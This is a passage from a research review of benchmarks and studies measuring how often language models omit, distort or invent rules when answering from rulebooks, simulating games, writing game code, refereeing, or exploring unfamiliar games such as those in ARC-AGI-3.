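Two of the four categories are most relevant here. On the 566 tasks about rule systems, which include game mechanics, the ten models averaged 17.3%, and GPT-5.1 again scored 23.7%. On the 471 tasks about procedures, the average was 18.5%, and GPT-5.1 scored 23.8%. Within rule systems, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, while most solved under 15% of those on mathematical systems. Dou and colleagues think the legal texts were easier because they resemble reference manuals, where a model can look up an explicit provision. That is mildly encouraging for sports with numbered laws. But most models solved only 5% to 10% of tasks with texts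 over 32,000 tokens, compared with roughly 25% to 35% of those with texts under 4,000.

These scores understate how many criteria the models meet, because one missed criterion fails the whole task. A rule-system task has about 15 criteria on average. If a model had an independent 89% chance of meeting each one, it would solve 0.89¹⁵ of the tasks, or about 17%. Real failures aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a model can meet most of the criteria and still solve few of the tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026), a later study that used CL-bench, also notes that answers can get the main reasoning right and still fail because they miss a few scattered requirements.

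Graders can invent requirements too, which would make good answers look bad. This seems to be rare in CL-bench. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried to trace about 17,500 requirements back to the tasks and their texts. It found a basis for 95.5% of them and none for 0.4%. For the rest, the excerpts were too short to judge.

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type:

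| Type of failure | Share of failures, lowest to highest model | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the text | 55–66% | 55.3% |
| Misused something in the text | 60–66% | 61.5% |
| Got the format wrong | 33–46% | 35.3% |
| Refused to answer | 0.3–3.3% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.1's shares add up to more than 150% because one answer can fail in several ways. Ignoring the text mostly means omitting rules. Misusing it means distorting rules or applying true rules wrongly, and presumably also inventing rules, since invented rules have no category of their own. Models with higher overall scores tended to ignore the text less but misused it about as often as the others.

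In one worked case, GPT-5.2 had to summarise the rules of a fantasy board game in exactly ten one-sentence points. It got the format right but omitted some rules. It mentioned summoning and magical elements without explaining how they work, and it left out how monsters choose their targets. Failing the summary for this is a bit harsh, because under the instructions it didn't have to be comprehensive or detailed. More importantly, none of the 14 criteria tests for rules that the game doesn't have, so a summary could add one and still pass.

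In another case, from the bird-themed board game Wingspan, a player has three bird cards, three worms and no eggs. Playing each card uses up one worm and one egg. GPT-5.1 worked out that playing all three would take four turns, one to lay three eggs and one to play each bird. Dou and colleagues found no error in its reasoning about the game. The answer failed partly because it was too long and didn't restate the starting position exactly.

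In a case about university rules, GPT-5.2 suggested that a law student take 18 credits in the coming semester. The rules allow up to 18 credits a semester but only 32 a year, and the student had already taken 15 that year, so the real limit was 17. The model omitted the annual limit rather than inventing a rule, but the effect on the student is the same as if it had invented permission to take 18 credits.

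Gemini 3 Pro failed one task despite correctly rejecting an invented function. A user of a drone delivery system demanded that the model skip the safety checks by calling a function that didn't exist. The model refused because the function wasn't in the documentation, but the alternative it proposed left out a required airspace request. It scored zero because it met only two of the four criteria.

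CL-bench therefore gives good evidence that models had trouble with unfamiliar rules, but little evidence of how often they invented any. Models also seldom face a gap they could fill with a made-up rule, because Dou and colleagues made sure that each text contains everything the task needs.

The models in these results date from 2025. A public leaderboard, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page draws on, collects newer scores. A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses long, untidy everyday material, such as four months of bank statements, and gives no partial credit. According to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, models solved 14.5% of its tasks on average, and GPT-5.5, a newer model, did best but solved only 22.2%.

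Short, clear rules cause fewer problems, at least for a strong model. *Witness* (2026), a set of interactive puzzle games, tested models with a card for each of eight games that explained how to win and how everything worked. A comparison prompt of the same length gave only general advice and the controls. With the card, the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 was 34.1 points higher, at 97.8, and the model solved every level in all 40 runs. It may still have believed false rules about these games, but none stopped it from winning. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B gained only one point from the card and reached 10.1, so having the rules was not enough for that model.

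### Baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes

CL-bench's error types are broad. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, separated the steps of using a rule more carefully. They gave models real rules in the prompt and set 816 problems on American Airlines baggage fees, National Basketball Association (NBA) transactions and US income tax. For each answer, another model, GPT-4o, identified which rules the answer had used. The researchers then calculated three measures for each rule:

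- Recall is the share of problems needing the rule in which the model used it. Low recall means omitted rules.
- Application correctness is the share of uses in which the model applied the rule properly.
- Precision is the share of uses in which the rule was relevant.

| Average over the rules | Airline | NBA | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 10 | 54 | 31 |
| Recall | 72% | 31% | 90% |
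| Application correctness | 80% | Not measured | 83% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Omitting relevant rules was a large problem, especially in basketball. Of the three measures, recall had the clearest link with a correct final answer. Models most often overlooked rules that apply only in certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag. They also did worse when the prompt included irrelevant rules.

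The final answers were often wrong. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved between 44% and 72% of the easiest problems, depending on the subject, and between 19% and 24% of the hardest when it had no worked example to follow. GPT-4o, also without an example, solved none of the hardest airline or tax problems. All of these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The types of error are more useful than the scores. Zhou and colleagues illustrate three but don't count how often each occurred.

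In the airline example, a bag is both overweight, which carries a $200 fee, and oversize, which carries a $30 fee. The policy charges only the higher fee, but the model omitted that rule and added the two to get $230. In the basketball example, a team is below the salary cap, which limits what a team can spend on players. The model misapplied a real rule by letting the team sign a player under an exception for teams above the cap, worth about $12.8 million, when the right exception was worth about $8 million. In the tax example, the model chose the right rule and numbers but multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56, which is $20 too much.

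None of these is an invented rule, and the method could hardly have found one. For basketball, GPT-4o went through a fixed list of the real rules and judged whether the answer had used each one. For airlines and taxes, it filled in the steps of the correct calculation from the model's answer. Neither form had a place to record an invented rule, such as a made-up handling charge. Such a charge could make the final answer wrong, but it wouldn't lower precision, which counts only rules on the list. Every model scored exactly 100% precision on airlines and taxes at every level of difficulty, but this may be due more to the form than to the models, so it doesn't show that the models added nothing.

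*DesignQA* (2024) tests models on a real but technical sporting rulebook, the 140 pages of rules for Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car. Some of its 1,449 questions ask whether an engineering drawing complies with a rule. *MCERF* (2026), which used the same questions to test better ways of finding the relevant pages, reports that models in the original work did significantly worse when a simple search program picked out passages for them than when they had all the rules. The search often failed to find the right passage, which leaves a model to answer from prior knowledge or guess. Models seem likely to invent rules in that situation, but a wrong yes or no doesn't reveal whether they did.

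### Why accuracy is not an invention rate

In the airline example, suppose six models answer the question "What is the surcharge for this bag?" and a grader checks only whether they give the correct amount, $200.

| Answer | Mark | Error | Invented rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | Right | None | No |
| "$200, and you must register the bag a day ahead" | Right | Invented restriction | Yes |
| "$230", after adding the two fees | Wrong | Omitted rule | No |
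| "$30, because only the lower fee applies" | Wrong | Distorted rule | No |
| "$250, including a $50 handling charge" | Wrong | Invented charge | Yes |
| "I can't tell from this policy" | Wrong | Refusal | No |

Two of the six answers are right, and two contain an invented rule, including one of the right ones. A model that always gave the second answer would score 100% while inventing a rule every time, and one that always added the two fees would score zero without inventing any. So when a grader checks only the final amount, a model's accuracy doesn't limit how high or low its invention rate could be.

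Stricter grading helps detect invented rules only if it checks for rules that aren't in the rulebook. CL-bench grades each task on many criteria, but as the board-game summary shows, these can all be about what an answer should include. The models tested failed to solve 82.8% of tasks on average, but we don't know how many of those failures involved an invented rule. Some answers to the solved tasks could contain one too.

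### Questions about things that aren't in the text

A better way to measure invention is to ask for something the text doesn't contain. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) did this with 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in tests that processed 172 billion tokens.

Roig started with a database of made-up facts and used templates to turn it into documents. Some questions asked for facts that were in the documents. Others asked about something that appeared nowhere in them, or about a detail that one document left out. Because the database determines what the documents contain, a program could mark the answers without a human or another model as judge. The database also justifies a closed-world reading of the documents, in which anything they don't state counts as false.

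On the questions about missing things, a specific answer counts as a fabrication. These are the rates for four of the models, each at the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) that gave its lowest rate:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
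| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, and the median was about 25%. Most models fabricated more as the documents grew longer. GLM 4.6 was one of the better models on shorter documents but made up most of its answers to these questions on longer ones.

Roig reports that no model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This result makes the effect of length look slightly worse than it is, because only 11 models took that test, and they didn't include four of the five that had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens. The fifth was Qwen3 Next, whose rate rose by only about three points over the whole range. A few weak models fabricated less with longer documents, although most of these also became less accurate overall.

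The study also gives direct evidence that measuring a model's accuracy is no substitute for measuring how often it invents answers. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had similar best scores for finding facts in a single document, at 91% and 90%. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the questions about things missing from the document, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 50%. The two models would score about the same on a test that covered only real rules.

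Of the studies here, only Roig's allows even a rough estimate for rulebooks, and that estimate requires some assumptions. Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13% of real chatbot questions. If the same share of rulebook questions ask about a rule that doesn't exist, a model would get 130 such questions in every 1,000. At the median rate of 25%, it would invent a rule in answer to about 33 of them, compared with about 2 at GLM 4.5's rate and 64 at Llama 3.1 70B's. These figures exclude any rules invented in answer to the other 870 questions, for which there is no estimate.

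Models could invent rules more or less often with real rulebooks than in Roig's tests. Roig's documents describe made-up things, so a model has little prior knowledge to confuse with them. A rulebook for a card game resembles many others that the model has read, which would tend to make invention more common. On the other hand, invention could be less common because Roig ran the tests at the end of 2025, when some of the models were already more than a year old, and included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many rulebooks are also shorter than 32,000 tokens.

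A model is also more likely to invent a rule when explaining a whole game than when answering a single question, because each additional sentence could contain one. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of containing an invented rule, about 18% of 20-sentence explanations would contain at least one.

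## Do models add rules when they simulate, program or referee a game?

Models do add rules to games, but in most of these tests they more often left out a real rule or lost track of the position. These errors are easier to study in games than in written answers because a program can work out the correct moves and positions and compare them with the model's. An exact comparison also sets an upper limit on how often an invented rule could have changed an answer, which ordinary accuracy scores can't do.

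### Simulating games with an exact checker

The most useful study is *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, which Maciej Świechowski and two co-authors released in February 2026. They gave four models the full rules of 35 games and asked them to simulate play. The rules were written in Game Description Language, a formal language for games, and an interpreter program supplied the correct answers. The closed-world reading is built into the language, so a rule left out of the description is not part of the game.

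A description in this language consists of facts and rules. A fact is a single statement, such as "Pac-Man is at 5, 3", and the facts that hold at one moment make up the state. Some rules determine which moves are legal in a state, and others determine the state after a move. In the stone game, the state might be {five stones remain, Ann is to move}. The legal moves are then {1, 2}, and if Ann takes two, the next state is {three stones remain, Ben is to move}.

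The researchers scored each answer in two ways. An exact match requires every correct item and nothing else. The overlap score, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of items that the model's answer shares with the correct answer, divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. Suppose a model counts the stones correctly after Ann's move but doesn't change the turn, and answers {three stones remain, Ann is to move}. Its answer and the correct one share one item and contain three distinct items in total, so the overlap is 1/3.

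The same arithmetic applies to lists of legal moves. Here the correct list is {1, 2}, and the player took two last turn:

| Model's list | Possible cause | Overlap | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | None | 2/2 = 1 | Yes |
| {1} | Invented no-repeat rule | 1/2 = 0.5 | No |
| {1} | Forgot that players may take two | 1/2 = 0.5 | No |
| {0, 1, 2} | Invented permission to pass | 2/3 = 0.67 | No |

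As the second and third rows show, the score doesn't identify the cause. Separate counts of missing and extra moves would at least help to distinguish restrictions from permissions. The researchers kept these counts, but their tables give only the two scores. They published the models' answers, so someone else could do this analysis.

These are the exact-match rates, averaged over the 35 games:

| Model | Next state | All legal moves | State after five given moves | Five moves of the model's choice, and the resulting state |
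|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Answers had to match exactly, so any invented rule that changed an answer would have caused it to be marked wrong. Invented rules can therefore have affected at most 4.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of the next state, 16.1% of its lists of legal moves and 26.6% of its predictions of the state after five given moves. The true shares must be lower, because the failures include every other kind of mistake, even misplaced brackets. However, the tests would miss an invented rule that made no difference in the positions tested.

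Chess shows that many failures may have nothing to do with false rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed all the legal moves in only 15% of chess positions. The average overlap between its lists and the correct ones was 0.78, about the score for omitting six or seven of 30 legal moves. Because its training data probably includes so much about chess, these errors more likely came from an incomplete search of the board than from false rules about how the pieces move.

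The averages don't describe typical games, because the researchers chose many of the 35 for being unusually easy, hard or complex. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from late 2026, which would probably do much better.

### Filling gaps in the description

The clearest case of added rules is the silent correction mentioned earlier. The description of a farming game called "farmers" lacks two rules for keeping goods. After each move, the interpreter keeps a fact only if a rule produces it again. Suppose a player with wool buys grain. Under the rules as written, the player now has only grain, but a model that silently corrects the description lists both wool and grain.

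Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing rules when the researchers asked whether the description contained mistakes, but during the simulations it applied them without comment. This is partly because the prompt required the state in a fixed format and prohibited explanations, so the model could not mention the gap. Adding the rules silently would suit someone who just wants a sensible game, but it would mislead a designer using the model to check a draft.

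Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact state in "farmers" 95% of the time after one move, but 30% after five. Silent correction may explain part of this drop, since players are more likely to hold several kinds of goods later in the game. The researchers don't report how many failures silent correction caused.

A similar assumption probably explains an odd result in two small versions of checkers. The starting state includes facts about both black and white squares, but the rules carry forward only the black ones, where all play takes place. The white squares should vanish from the state after the first move, but models often kept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the next state right every time in both games when the prompt supplied the current one, but it never gave an exact answer when it had to work out the starting state from the description and then apply one move. Its overlap was about one half, as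 expected if its answers contained twice as many facts as they should.

In both cases, the models seem to have assumed that things stay as they are unless something changes them. This is true of real farms and checkerboards, but it isn't a rule of these games as written. The error also lowers the averages. Without the two small checkers games, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match rate after five moves would be about 78% instead of 73.4%.

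The illegal diagonal moves mentioned earlier, from a game called "battlebrushes", look more like slips than the result of an invented rule allowing them. When the task was only to list the legal moves, GPT-OSS 120B and both Gemini models did so perfectly. A model working from a rule that allowed diagonal moves would have included them in its lists. The Gemini models presumably made the diagonal moves because choosing five moves and working out the result was a harder task.

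Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored only 30% in "battlebrushes" after five given moves, but the researchers found that it had repeatedly written the right facts in the wrong syntax, which their checker couldn't read. A false rule doesn't explain the low score, because it would usually leave most of the facts intact, and all of the failed answers had an overlap of zero.

### Changing the names

A model may also rely on the names in a description. If a piece is called a rook, the model might apply the chess rule that rooks move in straight lines, even if the description gives a different rule. To test how much names matter, Świechowski and colleagues replaced them throughout each description, left the logic unchanged, and asked again for the state after five moves.

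| Names used | Replacement for "cell" | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% |
| Random strings | "AoinIj6" | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | "term12" | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary words | "openvessel" | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between the original names and random strings could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Chance is a less likely explanation for the 12-point difference between random strings and ordinary words (p = 0.04). In one version of Othello, the model's score fell from 75% with the original names to 65% with random strings and 5% with ordinary words.

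These results suggest that a strong model can simulate a game without recognising it by its vocabulary, and that misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones. The researchers attribute the extra harm to the names' real-world meanings, which conflict with the rules. GPT-OSS 120B relied much more on the original names, since its score collapsed under all three replacements.

The test shows that prior knowledge of words can interfere with following rules, but not that it leads models to add rules. "Openvessel" and "calmcompass" may just be hard to keep track of. A more direct test would keep the familiar names and change the rules. For example, researchers could write a version of chess in which rooks move diagonally, then count how often a model moves them in straight lines.

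### Programs written from rulebooks

A program that runs a game has to spell out its rules, so an invented rule would appear in the code. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had three models write programs for 12 board games from rules in ordinary language. Each model wrote every game in three ways: freely, with a ready-made framework called Boardwalk, and by adapting its own free version to the framework. This produced 108 programs. The researchers disguised the games so that the models would be less likely to recall existing code. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with A and V in place of X and O.

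Of the 108 programs, 38.9% had no errors and 24.1% were unplayable. The error-free share was 55.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.3% for GPT-4o and 27.8% for DeepSeek-V3. These models were old by late 2026, so the kinds of error matter more than the rates.

In 34 programs, the code that checks moves was wrong. This count combines programs that accepted illegal moves with programs that rejected legal ones, so it doesn't separate permissions from restrictions. The researchers' description of recurring errors is more informative:

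- Most checkers programs omitted the rule that a player who can capture must do so.
- Most programs for Kharebga, in which players capture a piece by trapping it between two of their own, distorted this rule. They removed several trapped pieces at once when they shouldn't have.
- Most programs for Unashogi, a relative of Japanese chess, let a piece called the Kinshō move diagonally backwards.
- DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o often ended a game after the first move because the opponent had no pieces. Players win these games by capturing pieces, but only after an opening phase in which they place them on the board.
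- In Nine Men's Morris, programs often didn't treat neighbouring points as adjacent, because the printed board had blank space between them.

The Unashogi error comes closest to an added rule, because it gives a piece a move that the text forbids. But it is recognisably based on the piece's real rule, so "distorted rule" describes it better. The Nine Men's Morris error comes from a misread board, though it could look like an invented restriction to a player whose legal move the program rejects.

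None of the errors that Becker and colleagues describe is a wholly invented rule. But they tested the programs by playing one or more standard rounds by hand, which could easily miss an invented restriction. If a program for the stone game contained the no-repeat rule, a tester who never tried to take two stones twice in a row wouldn't discover it.

The wording of the rules may also have caused some errors. Becker and colleagues concede that their descriptions could have been unclear about forced captures, multiple captures and the Kinshō, although at least one program got each of these right. The six obscure games accounted for about 62% of all errors, possibly because prior knowledge helped with the famous games or because the obscure ones are harder to program.

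### Refereeing a role-playing game

A referee can invent a restriction by demanding something that the rules don't require. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested for this error and for the opposite one, failing to demand something that the rules do require. In Call of Cthulhu, a horror role-playing game, players describe what their characters do and a referee decides whether they must roll dice. The rules call for a roll when the outcome is uncertain and failure would matter.

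The researchers gave 22 models the same 5,376 cases. In 4,608 of them, the player needed to roll, and in the other 768, the action should have succeeded automatically. Skipping a required roll counts as omitting a rule. On average, models skipped 9.26% of the required rolls, from 2.84% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 21.20% for GPT-5.4.

Models almost never demanded a needless roll. The average rate was 0.08%, or about 14 needless rolls in nearly 17,000 judgments. Of the 22 models, 15 demanded none, and the highest rate was 0.65%.

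The control cases were too easy to show that models rarely invent restrictions when refereeing. They were routine scenes with no risk, and they covered only physical and investigative skills, not combat or professional ones. The prompt also told models to call for a roll only if the scene involved meaningful risk or difficulty. A harder test would include actions that look dangerous but are safe under the circumstances, such as climbing a high wall on a secure ladder.

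The test could not detect other kinds of rules that a referee might invent in a real game, such as a penalty for failure or a bonus for good equipment, because models could only say whether a roll was needed, name one of 16 listed skills and give a reason in up to 30 words. Models did misapply a real rule by naming the wrong skill in 5.64% of the cases where they correctly called for a roll.

Models skipped rolls more often when players used persuasive wording to make success sound certain. With plain descriptions, they made the wrong decision in 3.63% of all cases on average. The error rate reached 17.05% with the most effective persuasive style. The error rate also depended on which model had written the cases, averaging 17.00% for those by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.11% for those by GPT-5.4, partly because the scenes differed in difficulty.

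At least two people with experience of the game reviewed every case, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some judgments remain subjective. The newest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 5 from June 2026, skipped 3.61% of required rolls and called for one unnecessary roll. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.

### False rule or lost position?

Many studies report how often models make illegal moves, but these rates provide almost no information about invented restrictions. A player who wrongly believes that taking two stones twice is forbidden will take one instead, which is legal. An illegal move could come from an invented permission, but also from omitting or distorting a rule, losing track of the position or failing to follow instructions.

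Checking whether the illegal moves cluster around one rule can help narrow this down. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, gave six models the rules of Ludo, a full description of the position and a dice roll, and asked which piece to move. In Ludo, a piece must land exactly on the finish. Qwen-Plus chose an illegal move in 43% of the positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finish. Its rate was 3% in one of the other ten types of position and zero in the rest. It can't have been misreading every board, so it probably omitted the exact-finish rule or miscounted the squares. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, chose illegal moves about 40% of the time across most types of position, which is harder to explain by a single rule.

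Much of the evidence from chess points to models misreading the position. In *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), GPT-5 scored 97% on basic-rule questions, such as listing legal moves and updating the board after a series of moves, when it could reason before answering. The researchers read its wrong answers across the whole test and found misread boards, including pieces that didn't exist, as well as faulty reasoning about which moves were legal. They don't give counts, but models did significantly better when the prompt also listed where each piece stood. The list contained no rules and no new information about the position, so the improvement suggests that misreading the board was a large part of the problem.

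Giving a model the list of legal moves is less informative, because the list would help whether the model had the rules wrong or had lost track of the board. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 made legal moves 98.2% of the time with such a list and 68.4% without one. In a more revealing test from the same study, two reasoning models played without seeing the board and then had to reconstruct it. DeepSeek-R1 got it right 5% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1%. A model that tracks the board this poorly could easily make illegal moves even if it knew all the rules.

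Some illegal moves may have neither cause. According to *LLM CHESS* (2025), models sometimes chose a move that wasn't on a list of legal moves they had just requested. Illegal moves made up 37.9% of the mistakes in that study, and the other 62.1% were replies the software couldn't interpret as a command.

Two studies of chess commentary from late 2026 can't settle the question because neither has a separate category for illegal moves caused by a false rule. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) and *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) both define "legality" errors as failures to track the board across moves. The second study does show that reading a board and following it through several moves are different skills. Training models to write commentary greatly reduced their errors about the current position, but one version of the training led them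 to suggest more illegal sequences than before.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests knowledge of the rules more directly. It gave models 500 illegal chess positions, such as boards with two white kings, and told them to reject any position that broke the rules. Individual models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the positions. Accepting one suggests that the model omitted a rule or misread the board. The test can't detect invented restrictions, however, because it includes no legal positions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

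*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the causes. It follows a proposal in Liu and colleagues' earlier work on defining hallucination, keeping the rules and position fixed while changing what the model can see. Some of its roughly 350 chess questions are about the visible board, such as whether a piece is defended. Others are about the position after one or two imagined moves, or about earlier captures when the board is hidden. A final group is about legal moves, with distracting material from past games added to the prompt.

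| Error rate | Visible board | Imagined moves | Hidden board | Legal moves | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5, without thinking | 47.3% | 43.0% | 85.4% | 26.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 22.7% | 48.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking | 28.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% | 20.0% | 33.3% |

"Thinking" here means reasoning at length before answering. GPT-5.5 had a 48.3% error rate without thinking, but made about one error in the whole test with it. It presumably knows the same rules of chess in both modes, so its errors without thinking were mostly failures to work out the answer. False beliefs about chess could explain almost none of them, at least on these questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had more trouble with imagined moves than with legal ones, which also suggests that its main problem was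 keeping track of the board.

Another part of the experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues added a second description of the position, in standard one-line chess notation, but with two pieces swapped. This raised GPT-5.5's overall error rate with thinking from 0.3% to 4.0%. On the legal-move questions, though, 13 of the 18 model versions did better with the faulty notation than without it. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 90% to 46%, and the rate for GLM-5, an open-weight model, fell from 94% to 38%. The notation didn't include any information about how pieces move, so many of the original errors probably came from trouble reading the board. There were only about 50 legal-move questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

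Chess is so familiar that results on it may not carry over to new games. *HalluWorld* also tests models in simple grid worlds with fire, floods and pressure plates. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of the cause-and-effect questions about these worlds wrong, even with thinking. Both Claude models tested did worse on such questions with thinking than without. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate steps.

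Written rules didn't always help in these worlds. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was 28.4% without a notice board and 42.0% with an accurate one. That result comes from a single level. In the puzzle games in *Witness*, by contrast, a card explaining the rules helped Opus 5 a great deal.

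## How do agents come to believe in rules their environment does not have?

Agents often pick up a false rule when an early guess happens to work, or when an unfamiliar game looks like one they know. They keep it if they never try an action that would disprove it, and they tend to keep it longer once it is in their notes. Unlike a model that simulates a game from a description, an agent placed in an unknown game isn't given the rules, so it has to build a world model, its own working account of what each action does and what counts as winning.

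Here, an agent "believes" a rule if it treats the rule as settled in its reasoning or notes and acts on it. There is no rulebook to compare the belief with, but the game's program can serve instead because it determines what every action does. A belief in a rule that the program does not contain is the counterpart of an invented rule. Studies of these agents seldom separate such beliefs from other false beliefs, such as distorted rules, and most of their figures cover all kinds together.

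### Games without instructions

Much of the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones.

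Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. Later levels build on earlier ones, so a player who won the first level for the wrong reason will probably get stuck soon.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a typical person's. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps a rulebook of its own for these games, gives the formula for one level:

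score = min{1.15, (h/a)²}

Here h is the number of actions people need and a is the number the agent took. An unfinished level scores zero. If people need 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent got stuck or was just slow, and doesn't show whether it believed a false rule. When the test came out, the leading models scored below 1%.

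### Winning with the wrong rule

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, reviews 160 runs by two models that had scored very low, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18%). The reviewers wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Unlike a score, the recorded reasoning shows what a model took the rules to be at each step.

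The clearest case is Opus 4.7 in the game ka59, which has two characters and two target outlines. Opus wrongly concluded that a click teleports the active character. ARC Prize mentions a second character that the player can switch to, so the click probably switches control. The first level could be won despite this mistake, and Opus won it in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus added to its explanation of clicking instead of reconsidering it, decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

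In ar25, Opus worked out by its fourth step that movement is mirrored, and it won the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it also found the new mechanic, that the player can move the mirror's axis. Even after finding these real rules, it drifted into believing in others about punching holes and needing a flip, neither of which the game has. These are the purest invented rules in the review, since they don't seem to be garbled versions of anything in the game.

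Something similar happened in cn04, where the player has to connect shapes. By step 23, Opus had correctly found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it was trying to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal. By step 60, it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as progress. It had built a theory about a timer and about converting things, and it spent the opening clicking around for more of this imaginary progress. This false belief was about how to win rather than which moves are legal, but it still wasted the run.

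Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout. In cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint, but GPT-5.5 took the game for a simulation of falling sand or the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It. In ar25, it named the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This resembles the way written answers blend similar games, although the designers had tried to make these games unlike existing ones.

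The review doesn't count cases of invented rules, so it can't show how common they were. The most frequent failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for, which is closer to omitting a rule than inventing one. In cd82, Opus had identified by step 6 that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it didn't combine the two actions to copy the target picture. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.5 than for Opus. GPT-5.5's ordinary runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize used separate runs in a mode that encourages a model to describe how it interprets the game, which may have produced more interpretations.

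### What a win can show

An agent can win a level and still believe a false rule, because evidence counts against a rule only if that evidence is less likely under the rule than under competing rules.

Suppose an agent playing ka59 is 80% confident that a click teleports the character, which is false, and 20% confident that it switches control, which we can take to be true. After any result, its confidence in the false rule should become

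0.8F / (0.8F + 0.2T)

where F is how likely the result is if the false rule holds, and T is how likely it is if the true one holds. If both rules give the agent a 70% chance of winning the first level, then a win leaves it at 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14), which is still 80%. Any other shared figure gives the same answer.

A better test would be to click on empty floor. The character should jump there if clicks teleport it, but nothing should move if clicks switch control. Suppose nothing moves, and that this had a 10% chance under the false teleport rule and a 90% chance under the true control-switching rule.

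| What the agent sees | Chance under the false rule | Chance under the true rule | Confidence in the false rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wins level 1 | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| It clicks on empty floor and nothing moves | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| It repeats the test elsewhere with the same result | 10% | 90% | 5% |

One click is stronger evidence than the whole first level was. The result has a 10% chance under the false rule, even though the games have no randomness, because the agent may have misread the screen or teleporting may work only onto certain cells. The last row assumes that a mistake in one test doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

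*Memento 3* uses a stricter version of this arithmetic, in which a result either contradicts a candidate rule or doesn't. Candidates that the record of play contradicts are removed, and the relative odds of the others stay the same. If an agent gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, and a result rules out the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. This works only if the true rule is on the list. An agent that has only considered Breakout and Tetris can rule out Breakout and become more confident in Tetris when the game is neither.

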